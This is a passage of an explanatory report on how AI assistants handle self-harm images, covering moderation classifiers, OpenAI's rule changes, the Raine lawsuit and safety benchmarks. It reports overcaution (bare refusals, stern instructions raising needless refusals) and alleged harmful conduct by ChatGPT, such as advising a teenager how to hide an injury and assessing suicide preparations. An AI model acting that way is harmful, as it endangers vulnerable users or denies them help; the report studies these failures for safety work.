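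Alerts could also lead people to hide what they are going through. Some Koko users did not want police called, and 11% of the reluctant people in the Dutch trial said they were scared that others would find out. These answers concern crisis services, and do not show that anyone has stopped confiding in an assistant because of an alert. But a teenager who knows that Meta AI may tell a parent can easily open another chatbot, perhaps one with no safeguards, or send the photograph to a stranger.

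Meta is well placed to find out how often this happens because it introduced the Meta AI alerts in some countries before others. It can check whether supervised teenagers in the first countries became less likely to mention self-harm than those in countries that didn't have the alerts yet. A drop could mean that parents had helped or that teenagers were keeping quiet about self-harm, so researchers would also need to ask teenagers whose parents received an alert, in confidence, what happened at home that evening.

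## How an assistant handles a self-harm image

An assistant can offer a crisis line or alert a parent only if its software detects that something is wrong. When a person sends a photograph, several programs may process it in turn, and they can classify it differently. OpenAI's programs are among the easiest for outsiders to study because the company publishes a guide for developers and its rules for ChatGPT, and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death includes allegations about how its systems scored the photographs he sent.

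### From upload to saved conversation

A company can run an uploaded picture through a classifier before the assistant's main model processes it. Depending on the score, the company can block the picture, send it to a reviewer or let it through. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier for text and images, and in its guide it advises them to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. This is good advice for self-harm images, because a person whose upload is blocked gets an error notice instead of a reply.

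The classifier can miss a self-harm image or flag a harmless one, as platforms' classifiers do. It can also fail to run, in which case OpenAI's service returns an error instead of a score. A carelessly written app could then treat the picture as safe.

The main model works with numbers, so software typically shrinks the picture, divides it into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Shrinking the picture can remove fine detail. Even a sharp photograph may not show whether a mark is recent or whether the person made it on purpose.

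The model processes these numbers together with the typed message, the company's instructions and the earlier conversation, so it has much more information than a classifier that scores one picture at a time. A message from an hour earlier can change what a photograph means. But a model can process only a limited amount at once, so in a very long conversation the software may drop or summarise the oldest messages. A new chat includes nothing from earlier ones unless the assistant has a memory feature, which carries over selected facts. If those facts don't include last week's injury, the model will treat the next picture as the first.

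The model then generates a reply. It may recognise an injury and still respond badly, for instance by answering a practical question about the picture without addressing why the person might be asking.

A classifier can also check the assistant's reply, but often too late. Most assistants display their words as the model produces them, while OpenAI's developer service supplies the scores only when the whole reply is complete, and by then the person may have read it. Developers can hold the reply back until the scores arrive, and a short wait seems reasonable when someone has just sent a picture of an injury. OpenAI also warns that a refusal or a careful, supportive reply can be flagged because it mentions the harmful subject, so an app that deleted every flagged reply would sometimes delete one that directs the person to a crisis line.

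Finally, the company may store the picture with the conversation, and staff may review it. Outsiders know least about this step. OpenAI and Meta both say that people review some conversations before an alert goes out, but neither says in its announcements whether the reviewers see the photographs.

### What OpenAI reports about its classifier

OpenAI released the classifier in September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes it as based on GPT-4o, which ChatGPT also used, and as more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English. The fullest recent description, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026), lists 13 categories of harmful content. Three concern self-harm, which OpenAI takes to include suicide and eating disorders, and the classifier can check both images and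 text for all three.

| Category | What it covers | Score on text | Score on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts of self-harm | 0.841 | None published |
| Intent | A speaker who says they are harming themselves or intend to | 0.826 | None published |
| Instructions | Content that encourages self-harm or explains how to do it | 0.673 | None published |

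The scores measure the area under a precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of self-harm items that the classifier catches. The area summarizes the trade-off between them across all thresholds, so a score of 0.841 doesn't mean that the classifier is right 84% of the time. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that guessed at random would score roughly the share of self-harm items in the test. Because the scores depend on how common self-harm is in the test material, they may not carry over to ordinary conversations.

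The instructions category has the second-lowest score of the 13. This weakness matters because the category is the one most likely to catch a dangerous reply from an assistant.

OpenAI ran all these tests in September 2024, although it issued the document in 2026. It says the results do not cover more recent datasets or models. Its developer guide now shows the moderation service checking replies from GPT-6.2 Astra, a far newer model. If the service still uses the 2024 classifier, as the June document suggests, OpenAI has not published evidence that the classifier works well on text from newer models.

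The missing image scores matter more here because developers have to test for themselves how often the classifier misses a photograph of an injury or flags a surgical scar. Few developers have a suitable collection of pictures, and it would be hard to gather one ethically.

The definitions also leave gaps. The main category covers pictures that depict "acts" of self-harm, and it is unclear whether healed scars count. A picture of something a person intends to use to hurt themselves shows no act, so the classifier could correctly give it a very low score under this definition, even if the sender was in great danger.

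### From refusing to staying in the conversation

The assistant's reply depends mostly on how the company has trained its model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public rulebook, as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. OpenAI's rules on self-harm have changed a great deal, and the change is central to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes the successive versions.

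Guidelines from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, called for the assistant to refuse requests for inappropriate content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". Inappropriate content included material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm".

The first Model Spec replaced these guidelines in May 2024. It told the assistant to give people space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources where they applied. It also said the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". The February 2025 version kept that instruction and also told the assistant not to encourage or enable self-harm, normalise harmful behaviour, make diagnoses or recommend particular treatments. It did not list self-harm as disallowed content, but put the relevant rules under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

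The Raines argue that OpenAI dropped a clear safeguard to keep people talking. They say the new rules contradicted each other because the assistant had to stay in a conversation about self-harm without reinforcing it. They also object that OpenAI treated requests for copyrighted text more strictly than conversations about suicide. OpenAI has since added parental controls and other measures, but the Raines call these superficial because OpenAI has not restored the old refusal rule.

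The old rule was probably narrower than they suggest. They read it as forbidding any discussion of suicide or self-harm, but someone who writes "I feel like hurting myself" isn't asking for material that promotes, encourages or depicts it. If OpenAI did apply the rule that broadly, there were good reasons to drop it. Many of the reluctant users in the Koko trial just wanted to chat, and a flat refusal prevents people like them from doing so.

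An assistant can stay in the conversation without helping with self-harm, just as a good crisis counsellor keeps talking to a caller but declines to discuss methods. The two instructions are compatible, but the model has to follow both for hundreds of messages, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. If the safeguard fails while the rule against leaving still holds, the assistant will keep giving bad replies. The rule against leaving needed an exception for that case, such as handing the conversation to a person.

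Some clinicians want ChatGPT to step back much sooner. In an open letter in September 2025, quoted in the complaint, they recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by immediately explaining that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then directing them to someone they trust or a crisis line. This would prevent the intense attachment that the Raines describe. But someone with nobody to call would still need an answer to their next message.

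OpenAI has kept the supportive approach and tried to make it safer. According to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* (Becker's Behavioral Health), the company consulted more than 170 clinicians and clarified that its models should encourage people to seek support from real-world relationships. OpenAI later added principles for under-18s, and says it guides its models to take extra care when teenagers discuss self-harm or ask to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Meta AI seems to have kept more of the older approach, since it sometimes declines to discuss self-harm with teenagers.

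A company's written rules describe how it wants its models to behave, but the models may not always follow them. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's released models did not yet fully reflect the document.

The self-harm rules quoted by the Raines don't mention photographs. The February 2025 version's restriction on gore applied to what the assistant generated, and it allowed the assistant to transform material the user supplied. The assistant therefore seems to have been free to describe or assess a picture of an injury. The section on risky situations is more useful, because it told the assistant to suggest safety precautions, give generic advice, and avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong. For a fresh injury, that would allow basic first aid and a strong suggestion to see a doctor. It offers less guidance on a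 picture of an old scar, where the person may want to talk about something else.

### The photographs Adam Raine sent

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. His parents allege that within months it had become his closest confidant, and that it gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. He sent the photographs described in the complaint in the last three weeks of his life, after months of conversations.

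On 24 March 2025, according to the complaint, he wrote that he had just attempted suicide. He sent a picture of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice it. ChatGPT allegedly said it was noticeable and suggested how to hide it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see it and she had said nothing. ChatGPT sympathised and told him, "You're not invisible to me."

If the quotations are accurate and complete, this was the worst kind of failure for an assistant that accepts images. ChatGPT treated his first message as a question about his appearance. When it became clear that he wanted somebody to notice, ChatGPT presented itself as the one who had noticed and did not help him tell his mother in words.

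On 4 April he sent pictures of new injuries. ChatGPT gave first-aid advice, and when he played the injuries down, it moved on to his depression. He later sent another picture and asked whether he should have the injuries checked. The Raines say ChatGPT only suggested medical attention when it should have insisted on emergency help. Taken alone, each reply is much better than the one in March. But he had reported several suicide attempts in the previous two weeks, and a friend who knew that would probably have called someone.

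The last photograph he sent, on 11 April, a few hours before he died, showed preparations for suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT assessed them as a practical matter and offered to help improve them. When he made their purpose plain, it allegedly replied that it knew what he was asking, and continued.

### What the software recorded

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems scored every message and image as their son sent it. They say the software correctly identified the injuries in the March and early April pictures but scored the final one at 0% for self-harm risk.

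The complaint does not make clear which software identified the injury. The March reply it quotes described a milder injury than the one the Raines say the system recognised, so the chat model and the classifier may have produced different results. The complaint attributes the 0% to the service that OpenAI offers to developers, and it is uncertain how closely the software inside ChatGPT matched that service.

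The developer service returns zero for a picture in any category that covers only text, but self-harm is not one of these, so the classifier should have assessed the photograph. The classifier more likely returned zero because the picture showed neither an injury nor an act. The Raines contrast the score with the accuracy of up to 99.8% on self-harm content that OpenAI claims in its documentation. As the earlier example of rare images showed, software can be that accurate and still miss most of what it is supposed to find.

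The software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, according to the complaint. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the Raines say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book or make certain pictures of a public figure.

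According to the complaint, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did. This is weaker evidence than the flags, because chatbots write longer messages than teenagers do and a reply that recommends a suicide crisis line adds to the count. The flags suggest that a warning existed and led to no action. Well before April, there was enough to justify having a person read the conversations and decide what to do, though it doesn't follow that OpenAI should have ended the conversation 377 times.

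### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam Raine's death a tragedy and said that his full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dating from several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

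The same day, OpenAI said in a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the original complaint had used selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

OpenAI's account and the Raines' could both be largely accurate. The complaint says that ChatGPT sometimes listed crisis resources and gently suggested that their son reach out for help. A hundred such suggestions would matter much more if the replies around them had not discouraged him from confiding in his mother, as the Raines allege they did. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to establish what caused his death, as Molly Russell's depression did at her inquest. But they don't excuse a bad reply, because people with a history of suicidal thoughts are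 the most likely to need a good one.

No trial has tested these claims. The Raines are suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair business practices. In early 2026, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam Raine a legal duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it had caused his death.

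After a hearing on 30 January, the Superior Court of California (2026) grouped the case with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports that all 12 were paused until the court assigned a trial judge. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 and that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

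Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The alleged harms include promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage suicide. Four more private lawsuits followed the same day, and the organisation behind them expects them to join the California group.

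OpenAI had earlier asked the public to reserve judgement, saying in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. A trial could settle how ChatGPT handled the photographs, because both sides would have to explain the scores, and the full conversations could become evidence.

### Scoring a picture with its conversation

Even a perfect image classifier would have trouble with the last photograph, because the signs of danger were in the months of conversation before it. If 1% of people who are planning to hurt themselves send a certain kind of picture, and 0.1% of everyone else send a similar one for ordinary reasons, then receiving such a picture multiplies the odds that the sender is in danger by ten. The result still depends on what the odds were before the picture arrived. The numbers in the table are invented.

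| Earlier conversation | Chance of danger before the picture | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Some signs of low mood | 1% | 9% |
| Repeated talk of suicide | 50% | 91% |

A classifier that receives only the picture has to give it the same score in all three cases. If the company sets the threshold high enough to ignore the first person, it will also ignore the third.

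The simplest remedy is to score the picture together with the recent messages, and OpenAI's developer service already accepts both. But someone can spend an hour on homework between two disclosures, so the recent messages may not include the earlier one. The software could also keep a running total of flags for each account. The complaint says Adam Raine was sending more than 300 messages a day by April 2025. At that rate, 20 flags a week would be only about 1% of his messages, so his account's total would have looked abnormal even though almost all of his messages would have looked normal.

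Giving the chat model more context is not enough to solve the problem. According to the Raines, the model correctly identified what the last photograph was for and kept answering. A second model could read the whole conversation, including the pictures, solely to judge whether the person is in danger. Because it would not be writing the replies, it might be less likely to adopt the conversation's tone, although it could still miss some of the same warning signs as the first model.

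Context can also mislead, and as on social media, the resulting false flags fall mostly on people with a history of self-harm, who may send a picture of a kitchen only because they want to repaint it. A running record of someone's worst moments is also sensitive, so the company would have to protect it and eventually delete it. But if the assistant responds to a false flag by asking whether the person is all right, the mistake wastes only a few seconds.

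## Tests of assistants on self-harm images

Researchers can test an assistant by sending it pictures with messages and grading the replies. Few published tests cover self-harm alone. Most combine it with other dangers, such as crime and accidents, and report one overall result. OpenAI scores replies to self-harm images separately, but its test measures only one of the two errors that matter.

### Two kinds of error

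An assistant can help someone hurt themselves, for example by answering a practical question about a picture showing preparations for suicide. It can also refuse or alarm someone whose request is safe. A person might send a beach photo, ask which sunscreen suits scarred skin, and get a crisis line number instead of an answer.

The table shows why a test has to count both errors. Three imaginary assistants each receive 50 dangerous requests and 50 safe ones.

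| Assistant | Harmful replies to dangerous requests | Needless refusals or alarms for safe requests | Score for avoiding harmful replies | Score for avoiding both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Always does as asked | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Usually tells them apart | 3 | 5 | 94% | 92% |

The last column gives both errors equal weight, but a reply that helps someone injure themselves is far worse than a clumsy refusal. Safe requests are probably much more common than dangerous ones, though, so even a low rate of needless alarms could affect many people. Testers should publish the two error rates separately, because any single score includes an unstated judgement about how to weigh them.

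Refusals also get too much credit under both scores. Someone who sends a picture of a fresh injury still needs help, even if the assistant has said nothing harmful. A good test needs a separate grade for replies that are harmless but useless.

### Danger that only the picture shows

Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, scored replies on a five-point scale. Unsafe replies scored 1 or 2, safe but useless replies scored 3, and safe and useful replies scored 4 or 5. Two native Japanese speakers rated every reply, and a third person settled their disagreements.

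In this test, the message and the picture are dangerous only together. For example, the user asks about doing something with "this", and the picture shows what "this" is. Each prompt also has a text-only version that names the object, so the researchers could measure how much difference the picture made.

The researchers sent 80 picture prompts to each of five models. Twenty concerned suicide or self-harm, and the rest violent crime, non-violent crime and other dangers. The researchers give no separate results for self-harm, so the table covers all four categories.

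| Model | Unsafe | Safe but useless | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2% | 11.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.2% | 8.8% | 85.0% |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 7.5% | 87.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| InternVL3 | 23.8% | 47.4% | 28.8% |

LLM-JP-4-VL, a Japanese model, would score almost as well as Google's Gemini on a test that counted only unsafe replies. But most of LLM-JP-4-VL's replies were bare refusals, which would be of very little use to someone in distress.

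GPT-5's figures look better than they should because the researchers left out prompts that a content filter on Microsoft's Azure service rejected before GPT-5 could answer. The percentages are consistent with 63 replies, which would mean that the filter stopped 17 of the 80 prompts. A person who sent one of those would have got no answer. If those 17 counted as useless replies, GPT-5's share of safe and useful replies would fall to about 68%.

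Pictures made the replies less useful but did not consistently raise the share of unsafe ones. Across the five models, 45% to 50% of replies to picture prompts were safe and useful, depending on how the user worded the message, compared with 64% to 69% for the text-only versions. In one prompt about suicide, all three models that anyone can download gave a useful answer when the text named the danger. When only the picture showed it, one replied with a single word meaning "impossible", and another said that it was only a photograph.

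The models also gave fewer useful replies to people who said they were going to do something than to people who asked whether they should. For self-harm, this pattern should be reversed, because a stated intention is usually more urgent than a question.

Separate results for self-harm would have been imprecise anyway. A model that gives unsafe replies 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none across 20 prompts. Results also varied by language. Qwen3-VL gave useful replies to 96% of the picture prompts in English, about twice its share in Japanese, though only one researcher rated the English replies.

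*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), reports a larger effect on safety. In a pilot test of a small version of Qwen3-VL, 98.3% of replies were safe when the text contained the sign of danger, but only 53.3% were safe when the picture did. These figures aren't specific to self-harm either. They may differ from the Japanese result because Xiao and colleagues wanted the model to refuse or give a warning, while an irrelevant answer counts as safe on the Japanese scale.

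Xiao and colleagues also examined 200 failures. In 37%, the reply seemed not to take the danger in the picture into account. In the other 63%, the reply addressed what the picture showed but not why it mattered. Similarly, ChatGPT allegedly recognised Adam Raine's injury but then treated it as a question about his appearance. Better image recognition would do little to prevent failures of this second kind.

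### Danger that emerges over several messages

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on conversations of three user messages about everyday photographs. In half of the dangerous conversations, the user's harmful aim becomes clear only in the last message. In the other half, the user states the aim at the start and then asks questions that sound innocent. Each conversation has a safe counterpart that keeps the picture and two of the three messages, so an assistant that always refuses does badly on half the test.

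Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored the replies from 1 to 5, for caution in the dangerous conversations and for helpfulness in the safe ones.

| Model | Caution, aim emerges late | Helpfulness, safe counterparts | Caution, aim stated first | Helpfulness, safe counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.42 | 3.59 | 2.87 | 3.65 |

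Claude was the most cautious model when the aim emerged late. GPT-5.2 was more helpful in both settings, but much less cautious when it had to infer the aim from the whole conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models.

The benchmark's list of harmful aims includes self-harm, but Liu and colleagues do not report separate results for it and say the benchmark does not cover specialist fields such as mental health. The standard for a good reply would also need to change for self-harm. Once a user has stated a harmful aim, the assistant is supposed to keep refusing or redirecting later questions that could serve it, which makes sense for someone planning a theft. But a person who has just said they want to hurt themselves may next ask how to clean a cut or what to tell a friend, and refusing those questions would leave them worse off.

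The researchers limited each reply to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which might cut off a reply that acknowledges how someone feels, asks about their injury and suggests where to get help. On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-5-mini's average scores differed from the human averages by no more than 0.04. This is reassuring, but the model and the human raters could still have disagreed about many individual replies.

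### Warnings instead of refusals

Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) penalized refusals more strictly in *When Helpers Become Hazards*. Their benchmark, SaLAD, pairs real photographs with everyday questions. In 1,070 of the 2,013 cases, the photograph shows a danger that the user has not mentioned, and a model passes only if it identifies and explains that danger, so a bare refusal fails. The other 943 cases contain no danger, and a model fails if it refuses or is excessively cautious.

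The best of the 18 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 57.2% of the dangerous cases and 99.6% of the safe ones. People who checked its replies to the dangerous cases found that about 40% gave no safety warning and fewer than 1% were plain refusals, so its main problem was missing the danger. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

Lou and colleagues also tried telling three of the models to refuse unsafe requests and explain why. The instruction improved two of them, but the third, Llama 3.2 Vision, passed only 67% of the safe cases, down from 94%, and 24.5% of the dangerous ones, down from 32%. It refused more harmless requests, and in dangerous cases it often refused without saying anything useful. A company that responds to a bad self-harm case by adding a stern instruction could make both errors more common, and a test that counts only harmful replies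 would not reveal it.

SaLAD has no category for self-harm. The closest is health, which includes treating minor wounds and failing to seek help for mental health problems. Its scoring would need adapting, because someone who has injured themselves already knows it was dangerous, and a warning might sound like a telling-off. The specific response to a self-harm image might be to notice that an injury needs medical care. SaLAD's safe cases are a better model for testers, who could include ordinary photographs in which healed scars happen to be visible.

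### What companies report

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports on testing and risks that accompany new models. OpenAI's image test, which includes a self-harm category, combines pictures with requests that OpenAI's rules forbid and measures how often the reply is safe. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists self-harm scores of 98.0 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 99.6 and 99.7 for two versions of GPT-5.

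These scores are high, but every request in the test is one the assistant should not fulfil, so an assistant that refused everything would score 100. The test does not measure how often the same models alarm someone over an old scar.

OpenAI later reported in its GPT-5.1 system card that the version designed to reason for longer had become worse on self-harm prompts with images, and said it was working on improvements. When GPT-5.2 also failed some of these prompts, OpenAI checked the failures by hand and found that its automatic grader had marked some acceptable replies as unsafe. If the grader made similar mistakes with GPT-5.1, that model's decline may have been smaller than it looked.

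Automatic graders can also miss unsafe replies. Noe and colleagues tested two models as graders. Without a sample answer for comparison, the models caught only 24% to 34% of the replies that people had rated unsafe. When given a sample answer and the picture, GPT-4o caught 70%, but about 70% of the replies it flagged were safe. OpenAI's graders may be much better, but a high score is hard to interpret unless the company also publishes how often its graders agree with people.

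OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the image tests. It also reports that Astra handled more harmful requests safely while refusing fewer legitimate ones. The second comparison counts both unsafe responses and refusals of legitimate requests, but it covers sensitive subjects in general, not self-harm images.

Another of Astra's tests comes closer to the problem in the Raine case. It uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains. It also ran the test with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, similar to a running record of flags for each account. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so even these results do not describe its newest models.

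OpenAI's models score somewhat lower on difficult self-harm prompts outside the image test. According to OpenAI's card, the fast version of GPT-5.2 gave acceptable replies to 93.8% of these prompts and the slower version to 96.3%, compared with 92.5% and 93.7% for the two versions of GPT-5.1. OpenAI built this test from cases that its earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use.

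In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the models very rarely refused harmless requests but had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's own website. Apps that other companies build on the same models would not get those instructions automatically, so their users might still get the worse replies. Anthropic has released newer models since then.

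### Clinicians' ratings of text replies

Clinicians are better than a grader that only checks for forbidden content at judging whether a reply would help someone in a crisis. The largest set of clinician ratings comes from OpenAI's own text-only review of more than 1,800 replies in 2025. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

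That is a substantial improvement, but it does not show how often GPT-5 still failed. If 10% of GPT-4o's replies were undesirable, about 5% of GPT-5's would be. If 40% were, the share for GPT-5 would be about 19%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a larger reduction, of 65% to 80%, in replies to people in distress that fell short of what the company wanted. This figure covers mental health more broadly and also does not show how often the model still failed.

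The technology newsletter Platformer reports that the experts also disagreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable as much as 29% of the time. Some of this is probably due to carelessness or vague instructions, but some must reflect real disagreement about good care, such as how soon to hand the person over to a crisis line. A test that accepts only one answer in such cases rewards models for matching the views of whoever wrote the grading rules. OpenAI could publish the disputed replies with the experts' reasons, so that outsiders could see what the disagreement was about.

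These clinicians worked with the company whose products they rated. Independent clinicians should repeat the exercise with several companies' current models, using pictures as well as text.

### What the tests leave out

The public tests largely leave out the people most likely to send a self-harm image. The example pictures from the Japanese test show everyday things, and MTMCS-Bench uses ordinary scenes. Such pictures can test whether an assistant recognises preparations for suicide, which Adam Raine's last photograph allegedly showed. They provide little evidence of how it responds to a picture of an injury, perhaps blurred and badly lit, with a message such as "I did it again".

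None of the benchmarks has a set of safe requests about healed scars, where needless alarm seems most likely. Testers could borrow the paired design of MTMCS-Bench and put the same photograph of a scar into several conversations. The person might ask about sunscreen in one and say in another that the urge to self-harm has returned, so an assistant would have to reply differently to each to pass both.

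Three messages are also a poor substitute for months of conversation. OpenAI has gone further than the public benchmarks. In its GPT-5.1 card, it describes its difficult test conversations as typically very long, with bad replies from earlier models already in them. These tests show whether a new model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether it would have made the same mistakes, because earlier models wrote the bad replies.

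OpenAI tested Astra with its protections for under-18s switched on and reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol for self-harm, though the largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and activities. These results apply only to users whom the system already treats as teenagers. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would not get the same protections.

The biggest gap in these tests is that they don't measure what happens to the person afterwards. Graders can judge whether a reply seems kind and safe, but not whether it led someone to clean a wound, call a friend or hurt themselves again. The Koko researchers followed up with people several hours later. An AI company could do the same with consenting adults, comparing two replies that clinicians consider equally safe.

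### Why suitable pictures are hard to collect

A realistic test would need pictures that people sent when they were in distress, but those people were seeking help and did not agree to have their pictures used in a test. Asking for permission at that moment would be wrong, and asking later could bring back a bad memory. Lou and colleagues used public datasets, licensed collections and free photo sites, which works for pictures of kitchens and bicycles. But a photographer's permission to reuse a picture does not mean that the person in it agreed to appear in a test about self-harm.

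The law adds further limits. British and European data protection law gives extra protection to information about people's health, which would usually include a picture of their self-harm. Children may need a parent's consent, and some will have hidden their injuries from their parents. If a picture shows a child partly undressed, possessing it could be a crime. Removing a person's name from the file may not protect them, since a tattoo or a bedroom wall can identify them.

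These tests also require people to look at the images. Noe and colleagues warned their four workers about the harmful material, told them they could stop, and checked on them regularly by message. They also left out one category of the original test because its sexual images were too offensive. Graders of self-harm images would need at least as much care, particularly those who have self-harmed, whose experience would make their judgement valuable.

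Publishing the pictures would let other researchers check the results, but it would also put self-harm images back into circulation. Staged pictures avoid most of these problems. Digitalt Ansvar used special effects to test Instagram, and adults with healed scars could volunteer photographs for the safe half of a test. A model might respond differently to make-up than to a real injury, so a company could also test a sample of real pictures from adults who gave permission once they were well. Outside clinicians could grade the replies on the company's computers and publish the two error rates without the pictures leaving the company.

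## Working through the reply to an image

People need some idea of what a good reply is before they can grade an assistant's. The best starting point is the guidance for clinicians and others who respond to self-harm in person. It was not written for software, and much of it rests on experience because there have been few trials.

### What clinicians advise

The main guidance in England is *Recommendations*, part of the self-harm guideline (NG225) that NICE published in September 2022 and last reviewed in August 2024. The part most relevant to assistants is for people who work outside health and social care, such as teachers. Like an assistant, a teacher may be the first to learn of an injury but isn't trained to treat it.

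NICE advises these staff to be respectful and compassionate, deal with any immediate physical need, take the person's views into account, and make sure they know where to get support. As soon as possible, staff should find out how serious the injury is, how distressed the person is and whether they are in immediate danger. They should also check whether there are safeguarding concerns, such as abuse at home, and whether the person already has a care plan. In NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee says it found no evidence on how such staff should respond and relied on its members' knowledge and experience.

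NICE also advises against using risk scales, or labels such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or further self-harm or to decide who gets treatment. In 2025 NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* told all mental health practitioners in England to stop using them to predict suicide. It reports that five people in contact with mental health services die by suicide in the UK each day, and that staff had rated four of the five as low or no risk at their last contact.

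That figure is a good reason not to withhold care from someone with a low rating, but it does not show that the ratings are uninformative. If staff rated 98% of patients as low or no risk, and those patients accounted for 80% of the deaths, the remaining 2% would still have died at about 12 times the rate of the others.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) object in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* that NICE's evidence review on risk tools included only two studies. Both compared how well different kinds of staff predicted repeat self-harm, and neither tested whether using a tool helped or harmed patients. Fazel helped develop some of these tools, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the criticism of the evidence seems fair. On the other side, the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* cites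 a 2016 review that found no scale accurate enough for routine use after self-harm. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also oppose introducing tools before researchers have tested their effects on care.

An assistant's classifier also produces a kind of risk score, but nobody has shown that it predicts what a person will do next. A company can reasonably use a high score to bring in extra help, such as a human reviewer. A low score should not make the assistant less attentive, because NHS England warns that suicidal impulses can change within minutes.

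NHS England also discourages closed questions such as "Can you keep yourself safe?", which put too much responsibility on the person. It suggests asking "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" and says that talking openly about suicide does not plant the idea. It warns practitioners not to take a denial at face value, since shame or fear can stop people from answering honestly.

### The dispute over harm minimisation

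Harm minimisation is for people who cannot yet stop self-harming. It includes wound care, ways to delay or distract from an urge, and less harmful substitutes. The most controversial kind is advice on making self-harm itself less dangerous.

Many people who self-harm want to know about wound care. In *Exploring Support Preferences for Young Women Who Self-Harm*, Rheinberger, Ravindra and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24. Many said advice on looking after an injury was hard to find, so they had relied on other people who self-harmed. They wanted to know the signs of infection and when to get medical help. One had felt dismissed by hospital staff and thought that knowing how to care for an injury would spare others that experience. These accounts give an assistant good reason to explain wound care, but it shouldn't present this as a way to avoid hospital when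 someone needs treatment.

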